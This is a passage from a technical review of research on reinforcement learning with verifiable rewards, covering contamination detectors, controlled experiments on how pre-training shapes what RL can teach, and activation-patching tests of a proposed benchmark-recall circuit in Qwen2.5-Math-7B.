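Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for traces in the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. They expect a problem from the RLVR data to be unusually sensitive to missing information and unusually insensitive to rewording. To test this, they have another model write similar problems, blank out a key detail in each problem, and then write paraphrases of the blanked versions. At every layer, they measure three things:

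- how far the representation moves when the detail disappears
- whether it moves in the same direction as it does for the similar problems
- how much it varies between paraphrases

The detector compares these values with those of problems known to be clean and averages the differences over all layers.

The main test used 30 problems from the RLVR data of each of three released models, and 30 from AIME 2026 that none of them could have seen. The AUC was 0.80 for LIMR, 0.63 for Eurus and 0.54 for a version of Olmo 3. With so few problems, these figures are very uncertain. On the same 60 problems, Self-Critique's AUC for a later Eurus checkpoint was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.85.

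The two groups of problems also differed before reinforcement learning began. With five attempts at each problem, the base model behind Eurus solved 8 of the 30 from Eurus's RLVR data but only 1 of the 30 from AIME 2026. The older problems may have been easier, or the base model may have seen them in its training text. Either would give the detector a difference between the groups that RLVR did not cause.

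Gwak and colleagues therefore ran a second test on logic puzzles from a single source, after training Eurus and LIMR on some of them. The AUC was 0.62 to 0.72 for Eurus and 0.78 to 0.82 for LIMR, so the difference between sources probably doesn't fully explain the first result. It's still unclear what the detector is responding to. Its scoring rule counts movement in a shared direction as a sign of training, but the paper's appendix reports less of this movement for LIMR's training problems than for the AIME ones.

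### From one problem to a whole exam

None of these detectors is accurate enough to show that a developer used a particular problem. On Eurus, LaRA detected 19% of the training problems at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

A detector with these error rates could be more informative about a whole exam than about a single problem. On a 30-problem AIME, it should flag 1.5 problems on average if none were in the RLVR data, and five or more only about 1.6% of the time. If all 30 were in the data, it should flag 5.7 on average, and five or more about 70% of the time. Five flags would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the developer had used the exam.

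This assumes that errors on different problems are independent and that the tester chose the threshold using unseen problems of the same difficulty and style. Such problems are hard to find for a well-known exam, and the tests on released models show how misleading a poor match can be.

### Telling RLVR from earlier exposure

A model may also have seen a problem in pre-training, mid-training or fine-tuning. Tao and colleagues studied how such exposure affects detection using GSM8K, whose problems had probably leaked into pre-training data. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning on data that included half of the GSM8K test set. Self-Critique's AUC was 0.59 over the whole test set. They then ranked the problems by a perplexity-based score intended to measure earlier exposure. The AUC was 0.88 on the tenth of the problems with the least sign of earlier exposure, compared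 with 0.54 on a random tenth. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Min-kNN Distance and found the same pattern.

One plausible interpretation is that RLVR leaves a clearer trace on problems that are new to the model, because a model that already remembers an answer has little left to learn from the reward. But perplexity is a poor measure of earlier exposure and might mostly reflect how hard the model finds a problem. If so, the result would be much like Liu and colleagues' finding that detection works best on problems the model is still learning.

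The experiment also leaves out the comparison we most need, between problems the model saw only in pre-training and problems it never saw. That comparison would show whether pre-training exposure alone causes false alarms. Both halves of the GSM8K test set had presumably leaked into pre-training to about the same extent, so the AUC measures how well a detector finds RLVR exposure on top of earlier exposure.

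Some evidence suggests that imitation can produce the same trace. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model that learned from another model's written solutions. Min-kNN Distance separated the problems used in this training from other problems with an AUC of 0.76. The two groups may again have differed in difficulty, but the result suggests that similar answers aren't specific to RLVR.

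Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint should work better, because this accounts for what the model could do before RLVR, but it still isn't conclusive. In the TriviaQA experiment, RLVR improved the model's recall of facts from a different set of questions. A model might similarly get much better at a problem it remembers from pre-training, even if that problem was never in the RLVR data.

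### When reinforcement learning hides earlier contamination

Reinforcement learning can also make contamination from an earlier stage harder to find. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, three likelihood-based detectors averaged AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 on a model that had been fine-tuned on benchmark problems. After reinforcement learning, they averaged 0.50 to 0.61. These detectors depend on a difference in the model's confidence between seen and unseen problems, and that difference had shrunk.

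Having trained on the problems still inflated the model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. One detector that also uses a reference model degraded less, as its AUC fell from 0.89 to between 0.75 and 0.80. A negative likelihood test on a model that has been through reinforcement learning is therefore only weak evidence that the model never trained on the benchmark.

Putting benchmark problems into the reinforcement learning data had much less effect on scores than fine-tuning on them. After a short RLVR run, a Qwen model trained on half of the test problems averaged 39.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for one that wasn't. Finding a problem in the RLVR data therefore doesn't show that it raised the model's score, at least when training was brief.

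### A problem or a type of problem

All of these methods test whether the model trained on a particular problem. A developer can train a model on thousands of generated puzzles of the same type without reusing any, for example with Epoch AI's public chess puzzle generator. If a benchmark then uses newly generated puzzles, none of them will be in the RLVR data. A perfect detector would find that the model hadn't trained on any of them, even though it had practiced the task a great deal.

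For example, the detector should label 50 of RL-MIA's Knights and Knaves puzzles as clean, because the model did not train on them during RLVR. But it did train on 1,000 other Knights and Knaves puzzles, so if it does well on the clean ones, the skill could easily have come from RLVR.

The effects that make it hard to identify which individual problems were used in training might help to identify which type was used. Zhang and colleagues counted short pieces of mathematical reasoning that appeared in at least half of the model's answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200 of training, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for a sample of training problems and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones, an increase about 70% as large. Skills that carried over to problems outside the RLVR data also partly caused Liu and colleagues' false alarms.

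A tester who suspects that a developer trained a model on a certain kind of puzzle could therefore check whether the model's answers to new puzzles of that kind are more alike than its answers to other problems. But some puzzles have only one sensible solution, and RLVR on ordinary mathematics might make answers to many kinds of problem more alike. To rule out these explanations, the tester would need to compare the model with a copy that had the same training without the suspected puzzles.

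## Experiments that control both stages of training

Researchers who train their own models can keep a type of problem out of the training text, then compare a copy that went through RLVR with one that didn't. But they can usually afford this only with small models, and most of the tasks are artificial.

### How much a model must read before rewards help

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems set in places such as zoos and schools. A program generated the problems, so the researchers could choose how many operations each solution needed. They removed exact duplicates between the training and test data, and counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

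In the first experiment, the 10 billion tokens of pre-training text contained only problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran RLVR on copies of this model, using 200,000 problems and a different range of difficulty for each copy.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues found with released models. On problems with more than 10 operations, training with RLVR on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The model even improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which had appeared in neither the pre-training text nor the RLVR data. RLVR on problems well inside or far beyond the model's range didn't have this effect.

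The second experiment varied the text of the problems. Pre-training covered problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. RLVR then used problems of all lengths, split equally between the two settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, the model failed to transfer its skill to that setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

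Zhang and colleagues call 1% exposure sparse, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens of very simple problems in a single setting. Pre-training also included solutions to long problems in the other setting. RLVR therefore had to connect two things the model had already learned, and it could do so only if the model had learned the setting with the simple problems well enough.

The third experiment started with a model pre-trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and compared ways to divide a fixed amount of further compute between mid-training and RLVR. Some copies of the model received only mid-training on written solutions to problems of 11 to 14 operations, some received only RLVR on problems of the same length, and others received both. A little RLVR after a lot of mid-training gave the best pass@1 at 11 to 14 operations, while a larger share of RLVR worked better at 15 to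 20. On these hardest problems, Zhang and colleagues report that mid-training plus RLVR beat RLVR alone by 10.8%.

So rewards worked better once the model had read some solutions of the kind it would later have to find.

### Varying the amount of chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to vary both model size and the amount of pre-training data. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens. The models read and write only chess moves, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens.

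The next stage was fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles. For each puzzle, a pre-trained model with 200 million parameters proposed several lines of play, and a verifier such as Stockfish selected the best. The models learned to write out these lines as their reasoning and then choose one. The final stage, RLVR on about 62,000 puzzles, rewarded a model only if it found every move of the solution.

The researchers deleted every game that passed through a position in the puzzle or test sets, so item recall can't explain the results. But all the models had read chess games, so the study shows the effect of more or less exposure to chess and can't show how a model with no exposure would perform.

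For four model sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters, Shen and colleagues started RLVR from checkpoints at different points in pre-training. Scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty roughly followed this equation:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is pass@1 after RLVR with C units of compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. L is the model's pre-training loss, measured on human games left out of its training data. f gives pass@1 at C₀, and g gives the number of points that each tenfold increase in RLVR compute adds. g depends on the number of parameters, N, and even more on the number of pre-training tokens, T.

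Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after RLVR, with a rank correlation of 0.93 when RLVR was short and 0.99 when it was long. The gain per tenfold increase in RLVR also rose with the logarithm of the pre-training tokens (correlation 0.84). A model pre-trained on more games therefore started with a higher score and gained more from further RLVR, an interaction like the one in the invented two-by-two example. As the compute budget grew, so did the best share to use for RLVR, which rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

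Pass@16, however, stayed nearly flat during RLVR in the three larger models and sometimes fell, although it improved in the smallest. Extra pre-training often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RLVR.

To find out why, the researchers estimated the probability of every legal move before and after RLVR, using 128 samples of the model's reasoning for each position. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly raised the probability of a correct move already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred, which would explain why pass@16 hardly rose.

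Shen and colleagues describe the moves with probabilities below 5% as nearly absent, which understates how often some of them would appear. A move with a probability of 4.9% has about a one in three chance of appearing in a group of eight rollouts. If a puzzle needs three such moves, however, the model would solve it only about once in 8,500 attempts. How surprising the discoveries are depends on how far below 5% the moves were and how many each puzzle required.

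RLVR also made the models consider more candidate moves, but it didn't make them look further ahead. They still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

Chess models that do use ordinary language also depend on the text they are trained on before RLVR. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to name the best move directly. After RLVR, it played better than versions fine-tuned on other data, but its stated reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. A version fine-tuned on sequences of several moves played about as well, and its reasoning matched its moves.

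### Combining steps the model already knows

According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They first trained models on single functions, such as f and g, and withheld the combination f(g(x)). RLVR then taught the models combinations they hadn't seen, and the ability to combine functions transferred to new settings.

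In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues proposed in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR only makes each step more reliable, which is the explanation Byrnes's 20-step example illustrates. In their example, raising the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises success on the whole problem from 0.24% to 16.8%.

The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with about 3 to 12 billion parameters and four artificial systems of algebra. In one system, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25 and the model adds two strings position by position, starting again at A after Z, so that ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The models were trained with RLVR on 12,800 single-step problems and tested on 800 problems with two to five steps. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RLVR, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the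 average success rate on those improved problems was about 60%.

The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps correlated well with its success on whole problems (0.69 to 0.96). That supports the explanation, though some of the gain could come from learning the notation or answer format. Wang and colleagues didn't control pre-training either. The systems are also more familiar than they suggest, since adding letters in this way is a standard step in classical ciphers and another of the four systems uses a Rubik's Cube.

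RLVR also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously done well, though this mostly did not happen with Qwen.

Qu's own experiment shows that reliable steps aren't always enough. It used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. For example, rotating 41723 gives 17234, and adding 3 to the first digit of that gives 47234. The test problems required two to four operations and always included both kinds.

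Qu fine-tuned three small models on different combinations of examples, then applied the same RLVR to every version. The table shows pass@1 before and after RLVR on 150 new problems.

| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, plus 100 mixed problems | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, plus 300 mixed problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
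| Rotation and addition separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both separately, plus 100 mixed problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both separately, plus 300 mixed problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Models that had learned the two operations separately performed each one almost perfectly, but before RLVR they solved none of the problems that required both, even with 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models still solved none after RLVR. If success on a whole problem were the product of success on its steps, the models would have solved nearly all of them. Perhaps fine-tuning on single operations had taught them to stop after one. Whatever the reason, they had to learn to continue from one step to the next, and RLVR couldn't teach this without any successes to reward.

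Gemma was the exception, apparently because a few successes on the training problems were enough to get learning started. According to its training logs, before RLVR it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RLVR training problems at least once in 64 attempts, although it had solved none of the test problems. A test on new problems can therefore miss the successes that RLVR depends on.

The rows with 300 mixed problems also complicate Qu's attempt to predict the effect of RLVR from two measurements of the starting model, which are how often it solves whole problems and how well it performs each step separately. Models that had practised only rotation and mixed problems scored 0% or 1% on addition by itself, yet they used addition correctly in some full solutions, and RLVR raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. Testing steps separately can evidently miss a skill that the model can use within a full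 solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that adding the second measurement improves predictions based on the first.

### Shortcuts missing from the training text

Yuan and colleagues' result does not show whether RLVR created the combinations or only strengthened something the model already had from pre-training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make this criticism in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and address it by generating all of the pre-training text from known rules.

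The main task is to rewrite strings of letters. If the rules include a → qs and q → nd, the model can expand a into qs and then nds, or contract nds back into qs and then a. A small Transformer was first pre-trained on long random chains of single expansions and contractions. During RLVR, it received a string and had to contract it to a particular letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only if it reached that letter in the right format.

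At difficulty 1, the ordinary step-by-step solution fits within the limit. Each level after that adds one step, so at difficulty 5 the ordinary solution is four steps too long. With up to 1,024 attempts, the pre-trained model solved 62.5% of problems at difficulty 1, 6.25% at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After RLVR on difficulties 1 to 3, the model could solve problems at all five levels within 16 attempts.

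The model did this by taking shortcuts that did not appear in the pre-training text. Some went straight from nds to a, while others contracted two separate parts of a string at once. Step-by-step contractions improved first. From about iteration 5,000, the model used more and more shortcuts of the first kind, and by about iteration 12,500 these outnumbered single contractions. By the end, most of them were shortcuts the model had already used at earlier checkpoints.

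This is stronger evidence of something new than a rise in pass@k, because the researchers could check every step against the rules and the text. However, the test deliberately favours shortcuts, since the token limit rules out the ordinary solution to the harder problems. With more tokens, the pre-trained model might have solved some of them that way. But it also failed on 6 of the 16 problems at difficulty 1, where the ordinary solution fitted within the limit, so the limit probably wasn't the only reason it failed.

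The researchers also compared RLVR with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance faster than RLVR at first but then levelled off, and it led to many more invalid shortcuts. The reward didn't check intermediate steps, so an attempt could count as successful even if one of its steps was wrong.

RLVR can discourage such steps by also learning from failures. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Apart from details such as clipping, whether GRPO makes that step more or less likely depends on the sign of

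k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the successes, so the model learns to copy the shortcut.

The pre-training text still mattered a great deal. When contractions were rare in it, shortcuts never became common during RLVR. Abdulsalam and colleagues then made a version of the text with more contractions but fewer of them in a row, and it did little better. The model seems to have needed examples of repeated contraction, not just many contractions.

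A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a released model, to simplify Boolean circuits. Fine-tuning taught it to remove one logic gate at a time, with meaningless symbols in place of the usual gate names. For most circuits, the full method again exceeded the limit, which was 128 tokens. Before RLVR, the model rarely solved those circuits even with 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, using 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four levels that required shortcuts.

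One shortcut simplifies "X exclusive-or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. The model applied it correctly in all 20 circuits where it was useful, each with different variables. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also used a related shortcut that neither stage had required. It did not use a less similar one, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to X, in any of 11 circuits. Abdulsalam and colleagues' criticism of Yuan's experiment also applies to this result, since Qwen was surely trained on text about Boolean algebra. Hiding the gate names makes it harder for the model to use that knowledge but doesn't remove it.

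### Starting reinforcement learning early

These experiments keep the pre-training text fixed and then add RLVR. Another approach is to apply RLVR at different points in pre-training to see when it starts to work. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics. They then ran RLVR on checkpoints from throughout the run.

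After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. After 10 billion, RLVR alone did about as well as RLVR preceded by fine-tuning on one written solution per problem. When RLVR started between 4 and 10 billion tokens, it failed to improve the model in some runs, and the reported scores leave those runs out. The average across all runs would therefore be lower than the 18% reported at 4 billion tokens.

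RLVR was less effective on MATH, the harder benchmark, so the researchers tried two changes to pre-training. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same text, scored higher before and after RLVR but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training made the gain from RLVR much larger. The gain again depended on the pre-training text, although the extra text changed the total amount of pre-training as well as the share of mathematics.

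Bansal and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning explains why RLVR often fails to raise pass@k. In their experiments, RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it came straight after pre-training, but when it came after fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. However, 32 attempts are even fewer than in ProRL's graphs, and a model that already solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@32 of only 48% on it. The rise in pass@32 therefore doesn't show that RLVR made new problems solvable, because the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

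Fine-tuning also can't explain every case where pass@k doesn't rise, because Zhang and colleagues' models went straight from pre-training to RLVR and their pass@128 still didn't rise on familiar problems. Their pre-training text consisted of problems with worked solutions, though, so it may have had much the same effect as fine-tuning. In both results, pass@k stopped rising once the model had seen solutions to similar problems and could already solve many of them within k attempts.

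### Planting test questions in the training text

Unlike the studies above, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) deliberately exposed models to the test questions. Its experiment is the closest to the invented two-by-two design. The researchers continued the pre-training of four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, for 25 billion tokens. For one copy of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included the GSM8K and MBPP test questions five times. The other copy was trained without them. The researchers then tested each copy before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after RLVR. Both post-training stages used only the benchmarks' training questions.

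The contaminated copies' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in their training data, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of pre-training. It returned after either kind of later training, exceeding 2 points in all but one case and reaching about 4 points at most. Because the advantage before RLVR was close to zero, nearly all of the advantage after it comes from the interaction between exposure and RLVR, meaning that exposure made later training on similar questions more effective.

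Nobody could make this comparison for Soofi S. The result also means that a base model can show no sign of contamination when the finished model will still benefit from it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if two models each score about 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points by the researchers' method. That method treats the two scores as independent, which probably overstates the margin because both models answered the same questions, but it also leaves out variation between training runs. The effect's consistent direction across models and benchmarks is better evidence than any single gap.

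To see whether the advantage was only recall, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the copies on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, which contains altered versions of GSM8K questions. After fine-tuning, the contaminated copies had an extra advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After RLVR, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on HumanEval and GSMPlus.

Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that RLVR turned some of the leaked material into a more general skill. The leaked questions were good practice problems and used the same prompt as the later tests, so they could have helped as ordinary training data would. Recall might also help on GSMPlus, because its questions closely resemble the leaked ones, but it wouldn't explain the HumanEval result.

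The "clean" copies may not have been entirely clean, because both began as released models whose developers may have trained them on GSM8K. The continued pre-training also included 6.5 billion tokens of mathematical problems and solutions. Kocyigit and Yildirim therefore measured the effect of five extra exposures to the test questions on models already trained on similar problems, and their results do not show what RLVR would do without that earlier training.

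### Where the studies agree, and what they call new

How often the model succeeds before RLVR explains these results reasonably well. When the model already solves a type of problem fairly often, RLVR mainly makes it more reliable, as with short arithmetic problems and easy chess puzzles. When the model knows the steps but rarely completes a solution, RLVR can teach it to combine them if at least a few training attempts succeed. RLVR failed both with models that hadn't learned a necessary operation and with models that knew every operation but never combined them.

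Qu calls these cases amplification, composition-limited and acquisition-limited. The boundaries between them depend on the number of attempts and on which problems the developer uses for RLVR. A few hundred worked examples or a set of easier problems can move a model from one case to another.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "new", for which each study uses a different test.

| Study | What counts as going beyond the starting model |
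|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Pass@32 rises |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pass@128 rises, with every step correct |
| Wang and colleagues | The model fails a problem in all 128 attempts, then solves it at least 12.5% of the time |
| Shen and colleagues | A correct move rises from below 5% into the top three |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | The model uses valid shortcuts absent from its training text to solve problems it rarely solved in 1,024 attempts |

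Whether improvement on the five-step problem with a 0.24% success rate counts as a new ability depends on the test. The starting model has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts. If it did, Wang and colleagues would count an improvement to 16.8% as a new ability. With 1,024 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, so the same improvement would look like elicitation. Byrnes wouldn't call the ability new, no matter how many attempts had failed.

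To explain a model's score, it is more useful to ask what would happen without each stage than to decide what to call the result. In the string-rewriting game, the model without RLVR fails on the hardest problems, and the model without enough chains of contractions in its pre-training text never learns to use shortcuts regularly. Both stages are therefore necessary in this game.

### From small models to frontier systems

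At any scale, RLVR should improve a model only on tasks that the model completes at least occasionally. A larger model trained on more text will complete many more tasks at least occasionally, so RLVR should be able to improve it on more of them. Complete failure to acquire a skill should therefore be less common in frontier models than in these experiments.

The numbers are much less likely to hold for large models. If a model needed 1% of its pre-training text to cover a setting, a run the size of Olmo 3's would require 59 billion tokens on each setting. Hardly any specific task gets that much, yet RLVR improves large models on many tasks. The threshold probably depends on the absolute amount of text, or on how much the model can learn from related subjects, which is little when its pre-training text covers only zoos and schools.

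In a check closer to ordinary practice, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and ran fine-tuning and RLVR from 14 checkpoints. As in chess, models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after RLVR, and those pre-trained on more tokens improved faster. This suggests the relationship isn't limited to chess. But the researchers didn't withhold any type of mathematics from the pre-training text, so the experiment can't show which skills the model would have lacked if a given type had been left out.

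Real tasks are also harder to divide into steps. A programmer fixing a bug may need to read unfamiliar code, guess the cause and design a test, and there are usually several good ways to do it. Researchers can't list every step in advance and confirm that a model has learned each one, as they can with two operations on a string of digits. Developers of frontier models also use methods that most of these experiments leave out, such as RLVR on many kinds of task at once and imitation of other models already trained with RLVR. These methods could help a model achieve its first successes on a task it would never have solved through RLVR alone.

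## Looking inside the network for recall

If a released model's weights are public, researchers can look for signs of recall inside the network, even though nobody can rerun its training with one stage left out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B passes each token through 28 layers. The model's state at each token is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to it in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block transforms the result. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward blocks store much of what a model remembers, so recall might leave a trace there that calculation doesn't.

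### A proposed recall circuit

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* is the most detailed attempt to find such a trace. It examines Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards had greatly raised the model's MATH-500 score. The paper compares two groups of problems: those the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, which it treats as leaked, and those the model got right both times, which it treats as solved by reasoning.

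They first measured the perplexity of the correct answer Y, with T tokens, given the question X:

PPL(Y|X) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer perplexity fell during training with incorrect rewards, while its perplexity on the full text rose. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer perplexity stayed high. The researchers conclude that training built a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, while making the model worse at modeling the text as a whole.

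The rise in full-text perplexity is weak evidence for this, because nothing in RLVR prevents a model from getting worse at predicting the wording of questions. Perplexity also shifts in ordinary RLVR. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that the base model's original solutions become less likely as training continues, whether or not they are correct. The fall in answer perplexity is more interesting, but a model that got better at easy problems might show it too. LiveMathBench can't rule this out because it is much harder; the trained model scored only 21% on 100 of its problems.

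To find where the answers came from, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the original model on a problem, replaced its activations at one layer with those of the trained model, and checked whether it answered correctly. Patching feed-forward blocks restored more correct answers than patching attention blocks. Patching restored many correct answers from the early layers through layer 20, but far fewer at layer 21. The researchers propose that layers 18–20 trigger a stored answer and that later layers adapt to that signal.

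Patching alone doesn't single out layers 18–20, since patching earlier layers worked about as well. The researchers also relied on other measurements. For example, the updates to the model's state differed most between the two groups of problems at layers 18–20, and a simple classifier separated the groups best at layer 20. But these measurements would pick up any difference between the groups, such as difficulty or style.

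One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to identify recall this way. The problem gives the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 as a < x < b and asks for a + b, which is 4. In a successful attempt, layer 19 gave an early signal and layer 23 strongly favoured "4". In a failed attempt, the model answered 3, although layers 23 to 25 still favoured "4". The researchers take this as a stored answer that the model failed to retrieve. But in the successful attempt, the model had already worked out −1 + 5 = 4 before its final line. In the failed one, it had written "−2 < x − 1 < 4" and then failed to add 1 to the upper limit. In both cases, the later layers might have picked up a 4 from the model's own working.

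### Resetting layers and scaling neurons

A more direct test is to undo the training in some layers. The researchers restored the original feed-forward weights in layers 18–20 or 21–22. In the reverse test, they kept the trained weights in only a few layers and restored the rest. The table shows accuracy on the problems they treated as leaked.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
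|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| After spurious-reward training | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Training kept only in layers 21–22 | 80% | 32% |
| Training kept only in layers 18–22 | not reported | 46% |

Restoring layers 18–20 to their original state removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so these layers contribute to the gains. But the trained versions of layers 18–22, the whole proposed circuit, produced none of the MinervaMath gain when the rest of the network was in its original state, so that gain evidently required changes in other layers too.

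On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the problems that went from wrong to right stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers restored. This fits their explanation. However, restoring layers had more effect on the problems that the model had solved all along, which doesn't fit the idea that these layers mainly serve recall. The researchers attribute this to other differences between the two groups of problems, but such differences could also explain the MATH-500 results.

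They then picked ten neurons in each layer and multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. At layer 18, weakening the neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. The clean benchmark showed no consistent pattern. These effects are small. The accuracies for individual layers are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be on a test of 40 problems, where 4.4 points is about two problems. One of the highest accuracies, 57.5%, came from scaling neurons in layer 12, which is outside the proposed circuit.

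The researchers also used the correct answer to choose the neurons, favouring those that were highly active and that, when translated into vocabulary, corresponded to tokens in the answer. Strengthening these neurons could push the model towards the answer even if the model hadn't memorized it. In one case, the model had to sum an infinite series whose total is 2. After the neurons were strengthened, it made up the output of a Python program, listed partial sums that rose to 2.519, and concluded that they approached 2. The answer clearly didn't come from the working, but it could have come from the intervention rather than from memory.

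In a final test, the researchers weakened neurons only when a classifier at layer 19 flagged a problem as leaked. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then failed 19 of the 128. Accuracy didn't change on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, but the classifier flagged nothing there, so the researchers weakened no neurons. A better control would weaken the same neurons on clean problems whether or not the classifier flagged them, and weaken randomly chosen neurons on the MATH-500 problems.

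### Were the leaked problems really leaked?

All of these tests depend on how the researchers sorted the problems. Counting a problem as leaked because the model went from wrong to right assumes that recall caused the improvement, which is what the study set out to show. The original model also solved 78% of the "leaked" MATH-500 problems in the layer tests, so many of them can't have been far beyond its ability. The problems it always solved may include many it had memorized, since a well-remembered answer should be available before any RLVR.

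The model may solve each group of problems differently. When Shao and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards, most of the improvement came from problems on which it switched from reasoning in words to reasoning in Python. If the incorrect rewards had a similar effect, layers 18–20 might help trigger that switch rather than retrieve an answer.

The control models leave this possibility open. Llama and OLMo 2 showed no sign of the circuit, but they also hardly improved, so there was little to trace. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it improved a lot and seemed to remember the benchmarks, yet its patching results looked like those of Llama and OLMo 2. Some of its other measurements resembled those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-8B's contamination was weaker. They found better support in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where restoring layers 18–20 cut accuracy on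 38 "leaked" problems from 39.5% to 2.6%.

A better control would be a clean model that improves with random rewards, such as Mao and colleagues' OLMo 2 checkpoint, which improved on newly generated arithmetic problems. If patching gave the same pattern in that checkpoint, the circuit couldn't be specific to recalled answers. Mao and colleagues treat the proposed circuit as explaining particular benchmark gains, not the effect of random rewards in general. They also cite a 2026 study by Xi Chen and colleagues that found several very different circuits supporting the same task in one unchanged model, so finding one circuit doesn't show that the model depends on it alone. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, still calls the cause of the spurious-reward gains an open question.

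Even if the recall circuit is real, it might play little part in ordinary RLVR. The layer tests used models trained with spurious rewards, and correct rewards led to different behavior in Shao and colleagues' experiments. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the layer tests after training with correct rewards, ideally on models whose exposure they controlled, such as Kocyigit and Yildirim's paired copies.

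### A direction between reasoning and memory

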